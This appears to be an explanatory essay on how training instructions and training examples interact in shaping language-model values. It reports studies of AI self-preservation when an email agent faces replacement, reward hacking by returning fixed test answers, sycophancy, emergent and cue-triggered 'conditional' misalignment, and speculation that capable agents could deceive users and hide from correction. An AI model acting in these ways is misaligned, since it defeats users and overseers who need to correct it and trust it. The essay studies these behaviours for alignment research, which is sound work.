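At the start of training, the honest answer about the laptop scores log(0.9/0.2), or 1.50, and the false one scores log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. These scores reward or penalize the assistant's own answers according to the rule, without a grader or customer. In one experiment, researchers distilled a long system prompt for medical questions into a small Llama model. Before distillation, the model scored 59.4 without the prompt and 66.4 with it. Without the prompt, it scored 71.0 after ordinary context distillation and 76.3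 after the reversed version. A rule converted into training can therefore work better than the original prompt, perhaps because training also gives the model practice applying the rule to many questions.

### Anthropic's deleted instructions

Anthropic tried to reduce agentic misalignment with the simple version of this method, which samples answers under an instruction and then deletes the instruction. Kutasov and colleagues began with scenarios much like the tests and used a judge model to remove every transcript in which the assistant took the unethical option. Training on the remaining 10,000 or so transcripts, about 30 million tokens, lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the company's reward model worked even worse. The researchers think that the reward model, like Claude at the time, did not reliably identify proper conduct in these situations.

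They then added a short description of values to the system prompt while sampling the answers, and removed it before training. The best version described an AI that opposes deception, admits uncertainty and argues openly against unjust rules, but leaves the final decision to humans. They applied the same filter, so the assistant declined the unethical option in both datasets. Training on these transcripts, which included ethical reasons, brought the rate down to about 3%, and training on 85 million tokens of such data brought it down to about 1%. Removing the description is essential to this method. An inoculation prompt stays in the training examples and has a very different effect.

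Whether such data counts as instruction or example depends on what the answers contain. In one transcript, an assistant considers falsifying performance records and writes, "I am explicitly opposed to deception and must operate transparently within established rules." This nearly paraphrases the instruction that the researchers deleted from the prompt. Because the answer still contains the rule, the model in training learns to state the rule in general terms as well as to act on it. The transcript is a demonstration in form, but part of its text is instruction.

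Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but the added instruction may have changed the actions too. In the same transcript, the assistant goes beyond declining to cheat and plans to document the problem and raise it through proper channels. One could test their explanation by deleting the general statements from these answers and training on the actions alone. If the rate stayed near 3%, the reasons would have mattered less than they seem to.

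In another dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to shut down without human approval. The assistant declines to pick a number, explains what the choice depends on, and says that the operations teams, company leaders and perhaps regulators should be involved. Three million tokens of such advice lowered the misalignment rate as much as the 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader audit. Nobody in these chats asks the assistant to act on its own, so the tests were out-of-distribution for this dataset.

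The constitution affected this dataset at almost every step. Claude used it to choose principles and write scenarios, then drafted an answer with a relevant part of it in the system prompt. Finally, Claude reread the whole conversation and that part of the constitution, and rewrote the answer to fit the constitution better. Leaving out this rewrite raised the misalignment rate to 19%, almost as high as before any of this training, while leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions made little difference.

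This seems odd because the unrewritten answers also came from a model with the constitution's guidance in its prompt, and in the earlier experiment, sampling under a short description of values had been enough. The rewriting step must have added something, such as a closer application of the principle to the user's problem. So demonstrations sampled under a rule vary widely in quality, depending on how well the model writing them applies the rule. Kutasov and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that using the same prompts in RL with suitable rewards had similar effects. If that holds up, how thoroughly someone applies the constitution may matter more than whether the result reaches the model as a text or a score.

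### From attempts to written lessons

The conversion can also start with the model's own actions. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had small models play two puzzle games without telling them the rules. After each move, the model received a text description of what had happened, such as the player hitting a wall. The model then read the records of its games and wrote lessons meant to help on other boards. The researchers trained these lessons into the weights with on-policy context distillation. The procedure uses no numerical reward, though the descriptions include whether the model won.

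In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the model solved 7.5% of boards at first. It solved 7.8% after training with the raw records as context, and 21.4% after training with its written lessons instead. Lessons also seem to work better when they fit the model that uses them. On the other game, a 1.7-billion-weight model reached 31.1% with lessons from its own attempts but only 22.7% with lessons from a larger model's. The larger model may have suggested strategies that the smaller one couldn't carry out. Both games are very simple, and one has a board of only nine squares, but the results show that a model can learn more from a general statement than from the episodes it was drawn from.

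Even here, the lessons depend on instruction as well as experience. The researchers prompted the model to look for rules and winning strategies and to ignore anything that applied only to the current board. With a different prompt, the model could have drawn different lessons from the same games. In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) make this choice explicit with a memory system that reads each document together with an instruction about what to learn from it. In their example, a clinic's assistant should use recorded calls to learn when a nurse fetches a doctor, but not what doses the nurse recommended.

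### A coach instead of a judge

The same Microsoft group has applied the idea to tasks without a correct answer. When a judge grades an answer against a rubric, it often writes a detailed analysis, but ordinary RL uses only the final score. In the method of Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, the judge's model becomes a coach and the written feedback does the training:

1. The model in training answers a request.
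2. The coach reads the request, the answer and the rubric, and writes general advice for similar tasks. For a travel chapter that calls everything "amazing", the advice is to vary the adjectives and give concrete details.
3. A frozen copy of the original model reads the request with this advice in its prompt, and gives a probability for each token that could come next at every point in the answer.
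4. Training moves the model's own probabilities, without the advice, towards those of the copy.

The researchers compared this with RL that used the same rubrics and feedback model, but in which the feedback model gave only a score from 1 to 10. Both methods used 7,500 real user requests for training. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B when an unchanged copy of it provided the feedback.

| Test | Before training | RL with scores | Coach |
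|---|---|---|---|
| New requests like those in training | 78.1 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 34.5 | 37.3 | 40.0 |
| WildBench | 17.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 |
| ArenaHard | 29.1 | 30.5 | 31.0 |
| Creative writing | 73.8 | 74.3 | 76.0 |

The coach also did better than RL on most tests with another model and with GPT-4o providing the feedback. There were exceptions. For example, RL gave Qwen3-8B a slightly higher score on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o's feedback. RL also improved the score more than the coach did on the training requests. This fits the researchers' suspicion that RL partly taught the model what the judge rated highly, which helped less on new tasks.

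They attribute the advantage to how much information the feedback can carry. A score from 1 to 10 carries at most log₂(10), or 3.3 bits, while a page of advice could in principle carry thousands. They warn that this is only an upper limit, since most of a text's capacity may not help training. To test the explanation on a smaller model, they limited the coach to choosing one of ten fixed pieces of advice, such as "improve factual accuracy". That method scored 66.3, while ordinary RL scored 67.7, so putting feedback into words isn't enough to make it better than a score.

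In the same tests, most of the gain didn't require anyone to assess the model's answers. The small model scored 64.8 before training, 68.6 after training with the coach's advice, and 68.1 when the frozen copy read only the rubric, with no comment on any answer. With the rubric alone, the model still trained on its own answers, but the information came almost entirely from the written criteria. However, training this way lowered its instruction-following score from 68.0 to 65.6, while the coach's advice, which was based on the model's attempts, raised it slightly to 68.8. The researchers think a rubric in the prompt makes the frozen copy write more like a critic, which the model then imitates. Turning the criteria into advice avoids this.

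These are modest differences on models with at most eight billion weights, and each figure averages the three best checkpoints of a run. GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers in the final tests, though the researchers say that a stronger judge gave similar results. When they replaced the frozen copy with the latest version of the model after each pass through the data, Qwen3-8B's main score rose to 80.7, but its score for following instructions fell from 83.5 before training to 74.9. Richer feedback also can't correct a biased coach. If the coach rates confident sales pitches as good service, its feedback will explain in detail how to write them. The tests measured the general quality of answers, so it is still unknown whether coaching works as well for honesty under pressure.

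### What conversion proves

These methods make it hard to find value training that is purely instruction or purely experience. Anthropic's advice data consists of demonstrations shaped by the constitution, and RL with a rubric can teach a model a rule it never sees. Someone who compares "RL" with "instruction" could be comparing two ways of teaching a model the same document.

Instruction and experience can each be turned into the other, but they are not the same thing in different forms, because the conversion can lose information. In RL, a rule affects the weights only through the scores. Suppose one shop's grader applies the rule "do not mislead a customer to close a sale", and another's applies "never call a refurbished laptop new". If the two graders give the same score to every answer the assistants produce in training, two otherwise identical assistants will get exactly the same updates.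 Yet only the first rule forbids hiding a laptop's cracked hinge to close a sale. The assistants cannot learn this difference from the scores, though it is obvious to anyone who reads the two rules.

The same cause makes the reasons behind a rule disappear. An honest answer earns the same point whether the shop values its customers' trust or only fears a lawsuit, but those reasons could lead to different conduct towards a supplier who is unlikely to sue. A demonstration can keep the reasons if the answer states them, which may be why Anthropic's second set of transcripts worked so much better than its first. But demonstrations still cover only the situations someone thought to include.

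Turning episodes into rules loses other information. The rule "Check the stock record before answering" leaves out what the customer asked, how the sale fell through and whether it happened once or fifty times. In Sokoban, losing such detail seems to have helped. With values it could do harm, because a mistaken lesson is hard to correct once the episodes it came from are gone. An assistant whose evasive answers had often closed sales might write, accurately, that customers buy when the seller sounds confident. Context distillation would then train that lesson into the weights, although no one had rewarded a lie or written a rule in favour of one.

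## How instructions change what a model learns from the same examples

Suppose two shops fine-tune the same model on the same thousand honest answers about laptops, but one first trains it on documents about valuing customers' trust and the other on documents about avoiding lawsuits. If the two assistants later treat a supplier differently, the examples can't explain the difference, because they were identical. The documents can't fully explain it either if they would have had little effect without the examples.

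Researchers have run several experiments like this since 2025, and the results are the strongest evidence against treating instruction and experience as separate causes. Most train models on fixed answers. Only a few train a model on its own scored attempts, so there is less evidence about experience in the strict sense.

### Two reasons to prefer cream cheese

Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one principle. In model spec midtraining, Li and colleagues try to control which principle a model learns from such examples by first training it on documents that explain the reasons behind the spec.

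Li and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, on the same chat transcripts, in which an assistant states preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they like affordable things, American things, or just the taste of the cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a pro-American outlook. Before fine-tuning, they midtrained each copy on documents about a different spec.

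The affordability model preferred cheaper items even in areas the transcripts didn't cover, like art, transport and fashion. The other model gave more pro-American answers to questions about economics and culture. Models with the same midtraining and general instruction tuning, but no cheese transcripts, showed these values less strongly. The cheese transcripts therefore made one model more pro-American about economic policy, but only in combination with its earlier training. The result held across four training runs, though it covers only what the models said they preferred, not how they acted.

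A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model learns which kind of assistant wrote the transcripts roughly as Bayes' rule would require:

p(value | examples) ∝ p(value | documents) · p(examples | value)

Suppose that after training on the affordability documents, the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to the assistant liking affordable things, 0.02 to it liking American things, and 0.78 to it picking cheeses at random. An assistant with either value would certainly choose the expected cheese in all ten examples, while one picking at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. After the ten examples, the probability of the affordability value is about 0.91 and that of the pro-American value about 0.09. If the other set of documents reverses the starting probabilities of the two values, the same examples raise the probability of the affordability value only from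 0.02 to about 0.09. These numbers are invented and real training need not follow Bayes' rule, but they show why examples that fit two values equally well can't distinguish between them.

### Midtraining against agentic misalignment

Li and colleagues then tried the method on the scenario in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. They wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. The spec explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

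The fine-tuning examples were short conversations with one question and one answer, some with written reasoning and some without. The test instead required the model to use tools and work through a long series of emails. Nobody pointed out the opportunity to do harm, and behaving well meant accepting that it would be replaced. The table shows the average misalignment rate for two models from Alibaba.

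| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither documents nor examples alone came close to the result of combining them. That is clearly true of Qwen2.5, but for Qwen3, examples with reasoning alone produced most of the combined improvement. The documents could also partly replace the written reasoning, since both models did better with documents and plain examples than with only examples with reasoning.

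The researchers also varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000, keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Models trained with the documents did better at nearly every size and needed far fewer examples to reach the same misalignment rate. With the documents, Qwen3 needed about a sixtieth as many examples without reasoning, or a tenth as many with reasoning. But with the largest amounts of reasoned examples, Qwen3 approached zero misalignment with or without the documents. Either the documents no longer mattered, or the test was too easy to show their effect. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the curves mean little.

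This caveat matters because developers now train their models heavily on reasoning. The documents could mainly reduce the number of examples needed, in which case a developer with enough good examples might not need the documents. Li and colleagues call for harder tests to find out.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried the approach on a commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash. They listed a few traits they wanted Gemini to have, then generated documents, such as blog posts and forum threads, that described Gemini as having these traits, and chats in which an assistant displayed them. They tested the model in situations unlike the chats, including a role-play in which a client with delusions presses an AI therapist to confirm them. Training on the chats improved the results on all four safety tests. Midtraining on the documents improved the results on most of the tests and often added to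 the effect of the chats.

The team spent weeks trying to get midtraining right without success, and their early models often became less capable. Some of these models could name the traits when asked about important values but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Models could also learn the wrong lesson from the chats. In one early dataset, the assistant asked for clarification whenever a request was unclear, and the model learned to do so even when asked "What is 1+1?". Each example was reasonable, but the dataset didn't show when the behaviour was inappropriate. The team suspects that midtraining works better if the description of the traits also explains how to balance them and when not to follow them, though they haven't tested this separately.

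### When examples contradict the documents

In the cheese experiment, every example fitted both values. Baines and colleagues found that a small share of examples favouring one value can greatly change what a model learns. When 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples favoured profit, their charter-trained model mostly stopped following the charter. Similarly, a model midtrained on documents about profit chose the cheaper crew in 92% of test cases after ambiguous examples, but in only 46% when the same share of examples favoured the charter.

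The Bayesian sketch suggests why so few examples can have such a large effect. An ambiguous example is equally likely under either motive, so even thousands of them leave the relative odds of the two motives unchanged. But an assistant that follows the charter is very unlikely to reject the option the charter favors in order to save money, so 164 examples of this could outweigh almost any starting probability that the assistant follows the charter. Consistent with this, the researchers found that changing the mix of examples affected choices more than even large changes in the amount of midtraining.

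The conflicting examples made the model follow the charter less often and made its choices more sensitive to cost. Before the model trained on them, a much higher cost barely changed how often it chose the charter's crew. Afterwards, it followed the charter less as the extra cost rose. In separate RL runs with written reasoning, the documents still affected a charter-trained model's reasoning but no longer determined its choice. It often cited the charter, sometimes word for word, and then chose the cheaper crew.

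Examples can weaken a lesson from documents even when they don't directly contradict it. Baines and colleagues invented a version of the Python programming language with eight unusual rules. They midtrained models on documents about all eight, then fine-tuned them on programs that demonstrated only four. After fine-tuning, the models used those four rules more often and the other four less often. The models may have learned from the programs that the missing rules were unnecessary.

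These experiments mostly used one training run per condition, but they show that documents influence what a model learns from examples mainly when the examples fit more than one answer. If the examples used to train a shop's assistant include even a few profitable lies, documents about trust might not prevent the assistant from learning to lie.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

An instruction can also accompany the examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to short maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered general questions in Spanish and in capitals too. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" as a system prompt to every training example and removed it for the test, the model answered in English, but still often in capitals. When they used an instruction to write in capitals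 instead, the model answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

Both versions trained on the same answers. The researchers' explanation is that a model with the instruction in its prompt already gives Spanish words a high probability, so they cause little loss and training has little reason to change the model's general habits, while the capitals are still improbable, so the model learns those. The separation wasn't perfect, because the instruction about Spanish also reduced how often GPT-4.1 used capitals, though this did not happen when the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller Qwen model.

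In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. Training on the same code didn't seem to have this effect when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Tan and colleagues argue that the request worked like an inoculation prompt. If a teacher has asked for faulty code, the model doesn't have to become generally malicious to make the answer likely.

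Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, without changing the code, had a similar result. Models trained this way still wrote insecure code but were rarely misaligned elsewhere. Training on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused some general misalignment, and the same sentence reduced it. The prompt's content mattered, since a similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not the errors in it had no such effect.

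In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) independently studied the method in four settings. In one, they trained a model only on programs that passed the visible test by returning a fixed answer, and added an instruction asking for code that would fail on any other input. The resulting model wrote more correct programs than one trained without the instruction. In the other three settings, the method reduced abusive replies to Reddit posts, agreement with users' wrong maths, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

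Small changes in wording could matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the habit of agreeing with wrong answers much more than the same sentence with "respond" instead of "behave". For the programs, an example of cheating code in the prompt was among the best inoculations, so the added text doesn't have to be an instruction to protect the model.

### A simple model of inoculation

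Wichers and colleagues give a formula for how much of an unwanted trait the model learns. Let T(M, C) be how strongly model M shows the trait with prompt C. M₀ is the model before training, C₀ is an ordinary prompt, and Cₛ is the same prompt with the instruction added. Mₛ is the model after training with the instruction, and T\* is the level of the trait in the training answers.

The formula rests on two assumptions. Training brings the trait to the level in the data, at least when the instruction is present:

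T(Mₛ, Cₛ) = T\*

And a fixed fraction k of the change carries over to prompts without the instruction:

T(Mₛ, C₀) − T(M₀, C₀) = k · [T(Mₛ, Cₛ) − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

Substituting one into the other gives

change in the trait without the instruction = k · [T\* − T(M₀, Cₛ)]

Suppose a shop's assistant calls a refurbished laptop new in 10% of conversations, and the training data does so in 90%. Ordinary training would raise the assistant's rate to 90%. Now suppose the training prompts include the instruction "say whatever closes the sale", which would make the assistant lie 70% of the time even before training. Training would then add only the remaining 20 points under that instruction. If k, the fraction of this increase that carries over to ordinary prompts, is 0.8, the rate on those prompts rises by 0.8 × (90 − 70), or 16 points, to 26%. If the instruction alone made the assistant lie 90% of the time,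 the rate on ordinary prompts would stay at 10%.

The formula implies that developers should look for instructions that strongly produce the unwanted trait before training, which is easy to test. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, such instructions tended to work better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth case was an exception, because some instructions worked as inoculations even though none of them made an untrained base model write cheating code.

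The researchers also checked whether k is roughly constant by measuring eight traits, such as brevity and confidence, after four kinds of inoculated training. In most of the 32 comparisons, k was close to 1. Inoculation backfired in the same small experiment when they trained a model on answers that were both playful and empathetic, using an instruction to be playful. The model learned neither trait. An instruction to be playful already makes answers more empathetic, so it also kept the model from learning empathy, which it was supposed to learn.

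### Alice and Bob

An inoculation prompt should work only if the model already connects it with the trait. Tan and colleagues tested this by creating the connection themselves. They trained a Qwen model to answer in capitals when its system prompt was "You are Alice." and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob." They then fine-tuned the model on Spanish answers written in capitals, with one of these prompts above every example.

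The prompt "You are Bob." reduced the learning of Spanish about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice." also reduced the learning of capitals, but less than the explicit instruction did. The researchers report that such a prompt has no protective effect until the model has learned what the name implies. Even then, the inoculation may not be strong, as the weaker result for Alice shows.

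The sentence about Bob doesn't mention Spanish. It got its meaning from experience of a kind, the earlier examples of how Bob answers, and it then changed what the model learned from later examples. As with the invented Python functions, the text worked only because training had already taught the model what to do with it, but here it also influenced the next round of training. Both the instruction and the examples were needed to keep the model from speaking Spanish.

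### Does the trait disappear or only become conditional?

A model can do well on an ordinary test because it never learned a trait, or because it learned to show the trait only when the prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that the second often happens. They retested GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, and these models were almost never misaligned on the standard questions. When the researchers added similar wording about preparing class materials to the same questions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. The effect may depend on the model, since GPT-4o's rate with the class wording was only 0.3%.

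Inoculation prompts had the same problem. A model trained on insecure code with the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant also became misaligned under harmless prompts, such as one describing it as a truth-seeking AI. In another experiment, models were trained on facts that together pointed to Hitler, with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. With the training prompt, they did so nearly every time, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without inoculation. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the claim, so the models responded more to the prompt's words than to its meaning.

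Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, two of Tan's co-authors, have since developed a related criticism, which *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) discusses. An added prompt may work partly because it differs from the test prompts, so the model ties everything it learned to the training prompt. If this process, called conditionalisation, explained the whole effect, inoculation would only hide the trait until a cue brought it out.

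The formula of Wichers and colleagues separates these explanations. With an irrelevant instruction, such as "answer in English", the laptop assistant would still lie 10% of the time before training. With k at 0.8, training would then raise the rate on ordinary prompts to 74%, instead of 90%. That reduction comes entirely from conditionalisation, because the instruction didn't make lying any less surprising. The sales instruction lowers the rate further, to 26%, because of its content. Irrelevant prompts worked much worse in the experiments, so conditionalisation can't be the whole explanation. But the results on conditional misalignment show that part of the trait can remain and appear when a cue is present.

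Other ways of reducing misalignment have the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The model seemed harmless on ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. This happened without any instruction, since any feature of the training prompts that accompanies the bad behaviour can become a cue for it.

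In some experiments, conditional misalignment was lower when a model was trained on its own answers. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then repeated the inoculation prompt in the test. This produced misalignment about 22% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and about 12% when GPT-4.1 had written them. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers, similar-looking prompts no longer had any effect. But the advantage didn't hold for every model, and the models were still imitating selected answers, not learning from a reward.

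### Teaching the meaning of a cue in advance

O'Brien and colleagues tried to combine midtraining with inoculation. They added a new token to a model's vocabulary, choosing an invented one because it has no associations from pretraining that could interfere. They then midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AIs misbehave in a quarantine mode, marked by the new token, but behave well everywhere else. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice with the new token in the system prompt, and tested it without the token.

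Midtraining on the documents reduced misalignment in a model with 120 billion weights. Without midtraining, a model fine-tuned with the same system prompts gave misaligned answers 49% of the time on new questions about risky advice and 41% of the time on broader tests. With midtraining, the rates were 21% and 17%. The midtrained model still picked up harmless features of the answers, such as writing in German. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than midtraining on risky advice and about equally well on the broader tests.

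Documents in which the special mode only made an AI relate everything to baking also reduced misalignment, though less than documents about unsafe behaviour did. This again suggests some conditionalisation. Using 1.8 billion tokens of documents worked less well than using 300 million, and the method was unreliable on a smaller model from the same family.

These researchers also used RL, so this is one of the few tests of experience in the strict sense. A judge model rewarded the model being trained for giving dangerous advice. Without any intervention, the model became misaligned on almost every test. When it was first trained on documents about several kinds of unsafe behaviour, and the training prompt included the token, misalignment stayed low in every run when the token was absent. Inoculation prompting failed to contain misalignment in at least one run. The reward rule was the same,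 but what the model learned from it about other situations depended on the earlier documents and the wording of the prompt.

When the researchers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, the protection weakened. Adding similar formatting instructions to the test questions brought back some of the misalignment. Formatting had become another cue for bad behaviour, although none of the documents had connected the two.

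### Measuring the interaction

All these results are cases of interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Suppose I is 1 if a model receives a certain text and 0 if it doesn't, and E is 1 if it trains on certain examples or rewards and 0 if it doesn't. We can then write the four possible results as

outcome = a + b·I + c·E + d·I·E

Here a is the outcome with neither, b is what the text adds on its own, and c is what the examples add on their own. With both, the outcome is a + b + c + d. Solving for d gives

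d = (both) − (text only) − (examples only) + (neither)

If d is zero, the two effects add up, and researchers can study each separately. If d isn't zero, the examples have an effect of c without the text and c + d with it, so they have no single effect to report.

For Qwen3-32B, Li and colleagues found misalignment rates of 54% with neither, 14% with reasoned examples and 7% with documents and examples. The rate for documents alone is invented here for illustration. If it were 40%, then d would be 7 − 40 − 14 + 54, or 7 points. A positive d means that the combination reduced misalignment by less than the sum of the separate reductions. (The calculation treats the examples as the same in both conditions that include them.)

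Part of the reason is that a percentage can't fall below zero. The separate reductions are 14 and 40 points, which would take the rate from 54% exactly to 0%. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), have no such limit. They are also a natural scale for training. In the simplest laptop model, with one weight and two answers, the weight z that each training step moved was the log-odds of the honest answer. On this scale,

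d = −2.59 − (−0.41) − (−1.82) + 0.16 ≈ −0.21

after rounding. The sign has changed. Measured in log-odds, the combination did slightly better than the separate effects would predict. The table shows what happens for other invented values.

| Documents alone (invented) | d in percentage points | d in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | +12 | 0.0 |
| 40% | +7 | −0.2 |
| 47% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 50% | −3 | −0.6 |

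The interaction is zero on one scale in the first row and on the other in the third. Anyone who reports that documents and examples "reinforce each other" on Qwen3 therefore has to name the scale. The conclusion is safer for Qwen2.5-32B. Its rates were 68%, 48% and 5%, so d is negative on both scales if documents alone left the rate above 25%. That seems likely, since documents alone came nowhere near 5%.

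To study a related question, O'Brien and colleagues tested their midtrained model in all four conditions, before and after fine-tuning on risky advice, with and without a prompt saying the model was "in quarantine mode". The prompt said this in ordinary words, without the special token. The table shows the model's misalignment on the broader tests.

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt mentioning quarantine |
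|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2% | 2% |
| After fine-tuning | 17% | 37% |

The interaction, d, is 37 − 2 − 17 + 2 = 20 percentage points, which is more than the 15 points that fine-tuning added with the ordinary prompt. In log-odds, d is about 1.05, which is still above zero but less than half of the 2.31 that fine-tuning added with that prompt.

The prompt made no measurable difference before fine-tuning, so the two cells in the top row are equal, while those in the bottom row differ. Rescaling the rates cannot change either fact as long as higher rates still get higher values. On any such scale, therefore, the effect of the prompt depends on fine-tuning.

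The same is true of inoculation prompting. An instruction above a training example has no effect on later conversations unless someone trains the model on that example, so b is exactly zero when the test omits the instruction. In the laptop example, a is 10%, c is 80 points, and d is 16 − 80, or −64 points. Because the instruction has a large effect, but only with training, no rescaling can make its effect a separate amount that adds to the effect of the examples. This is stronger evidence against clean separation than the more impressive misalignment rates from model spec midtraining.

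### Bricks, mortar and shares of a value

When instructions and examples interact, a model's good behaviour can't be divided into a share from each. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made a similar point about genes and environment in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974). If two men build a wall by laying bricks separately, counting each man's bricks gives his share. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, measuring the volumes of brick and mortar doesn't show how much of the wall each man built.

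For the same training run, the share of the improvement credited to the documents depends on whether we count them before or after the examples. In Qwen2.5-32B, documents and examples together lowered the misalignment rate by 63 points, from 68% to 5%. Suppose, again with an invented number, that documents alone would have lowered it to 50%. If we count the documents first, they account for 18 points, or 29% of the total drop. If we count the examples first, the examples account for 20 points and the documents for the other 43, or 68%.

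Averaging the two orders would credit the documents with 30.5 points, or 48%. Economists use this rule, called the Shapley value, to divide the gains from a joint project. It may be fair for that purpose, but the 30.5 points aren't a fact about the model, since no version of Qwen2.5 improved by that much because of the documents.

Lewontin also criticised the practice of measuring causes by how much of the variation in a population they explain, because the result depends on which population one studies. If a company trains all its models on the same documents and changes only the examples, the examples will explain all the differences between its models, even if they would have little effect without the documents. Another company that changes only its documents could reach the opposite conclusion about the same kind of training.

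The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), distinguished how much a cause contributed to an effect from how much difference it made. In Newtonian physics, when gravity and an electric charge both pull on a particle, physicists can say how much each contributed because they can calculate the two forces separately and add them. No known rule divides a trained model's behaviour between the documents and the examples in this way. But researchers can still find out what difference the documents made in a particular setting by comparing models that differ only in whether they had them.

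The documents' effect depends on the setting. In models that also trained on examples, the documents lowered misalignment by 43 points on Qwen2.5-32B and by 7 points on Qwen3-32B. With enough reasoned examples, the documents made almost no difference on Qwen3.

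## What learning from its own actions adds

Instruction and experience might make different contributions to a model's values, even if their effects depend on each other. The best reason for distinguishing them is that a model that acts gets feedback on what it did, whereas people who write documents and demonstrations have to guess what it will need to know.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, define experience as data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. They expect it to become far more important than human text, partly because developers have nearly used up the text that could still improve a strong system. They also argue that text contains only what people already believe. A system trained on expert reasoning 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained 300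 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People replaced each view by testing it against the world. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for formal mathematics, as an example of what acting can add. It began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

In most RL for chatbots, a person judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. "Welcome to the Era of Experience" calls this prejudgement and argues that it limits a system to strategies its judges can already appreciate. The paper favors grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty provides a grounded reward. For a shop's AI assistant, a reviewer's helpfulness score would be prejudgement, and a customer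 returning the laptop it recommended two weeks later would be a grounded signal.

In other ways their idea of experience is broader than the one used here. They count adaptation within the prompt as learning, even if no weights change. They also add in a footnote that learning from experience doesn't rule out learning from people. A dog has only its own experience to learn from, but its dealings with humans belong to that experience.

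A single grounded signal, such as profit, wouldn't produce an assistant that does what its users want. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest making the reward function a neural network that combines signals to suit the user's goal. If a user asks for help getting fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent learns to increase this combined reward, while the user's reported satisfaction gradually changes how the network combines the signals. They hope people could correct a bad reward this way before it does much harm, though they admit there is no guarantee. The proposal also reintroduces instruction, because the user's request determines which consequences count toward the reward.

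Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that agents of this kind could become extremely capable, but he replied in 2025 that the proposal leaves open how such an agent would come to care about people. An agent learns what people want and what upsets them by watching them, but it can use that knowledge to manipulate them as well as to help them. Whether it minds upsetting someone depends on its reward. A powerful agent could improve a user's heart rate and step count by forcing him to exercise, or get good satisfaction reports by deceiving or threatening him. Letting a network choose among many combinations of signals doesn't help if every combination would reward something terrible when pursued far enough. Gradual correction could also fail, because a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the corrections and hide what it was doing.

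Byrnes exempts today's language models from much of this argument because they get most of their behaviour, including their kindness, from predicting human text. If he is right, models can learn something from text that agents don't learn by default from the consequences of their actions. His argument is about agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reward, and he thinks a reward that would make them care probably exists, although nobody has found it. The argument is no reason to think that a model that learned decent habits from text couldn't improve them by acting.

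### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The technical argument for letting a learner act is about which situations, called states, it trains on. For the shop's assistant, the state is the conversation so far.

1. A demonstrator handles some conversations, and the learner trains on the states that the demonstrator reached.
2. When the learner acts for itself, its own messages become part of the next state.
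3. If it makes a mistake, it may enter a state that the demonstrator never reached, so it has no example of what to do there.
4. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from its training data.

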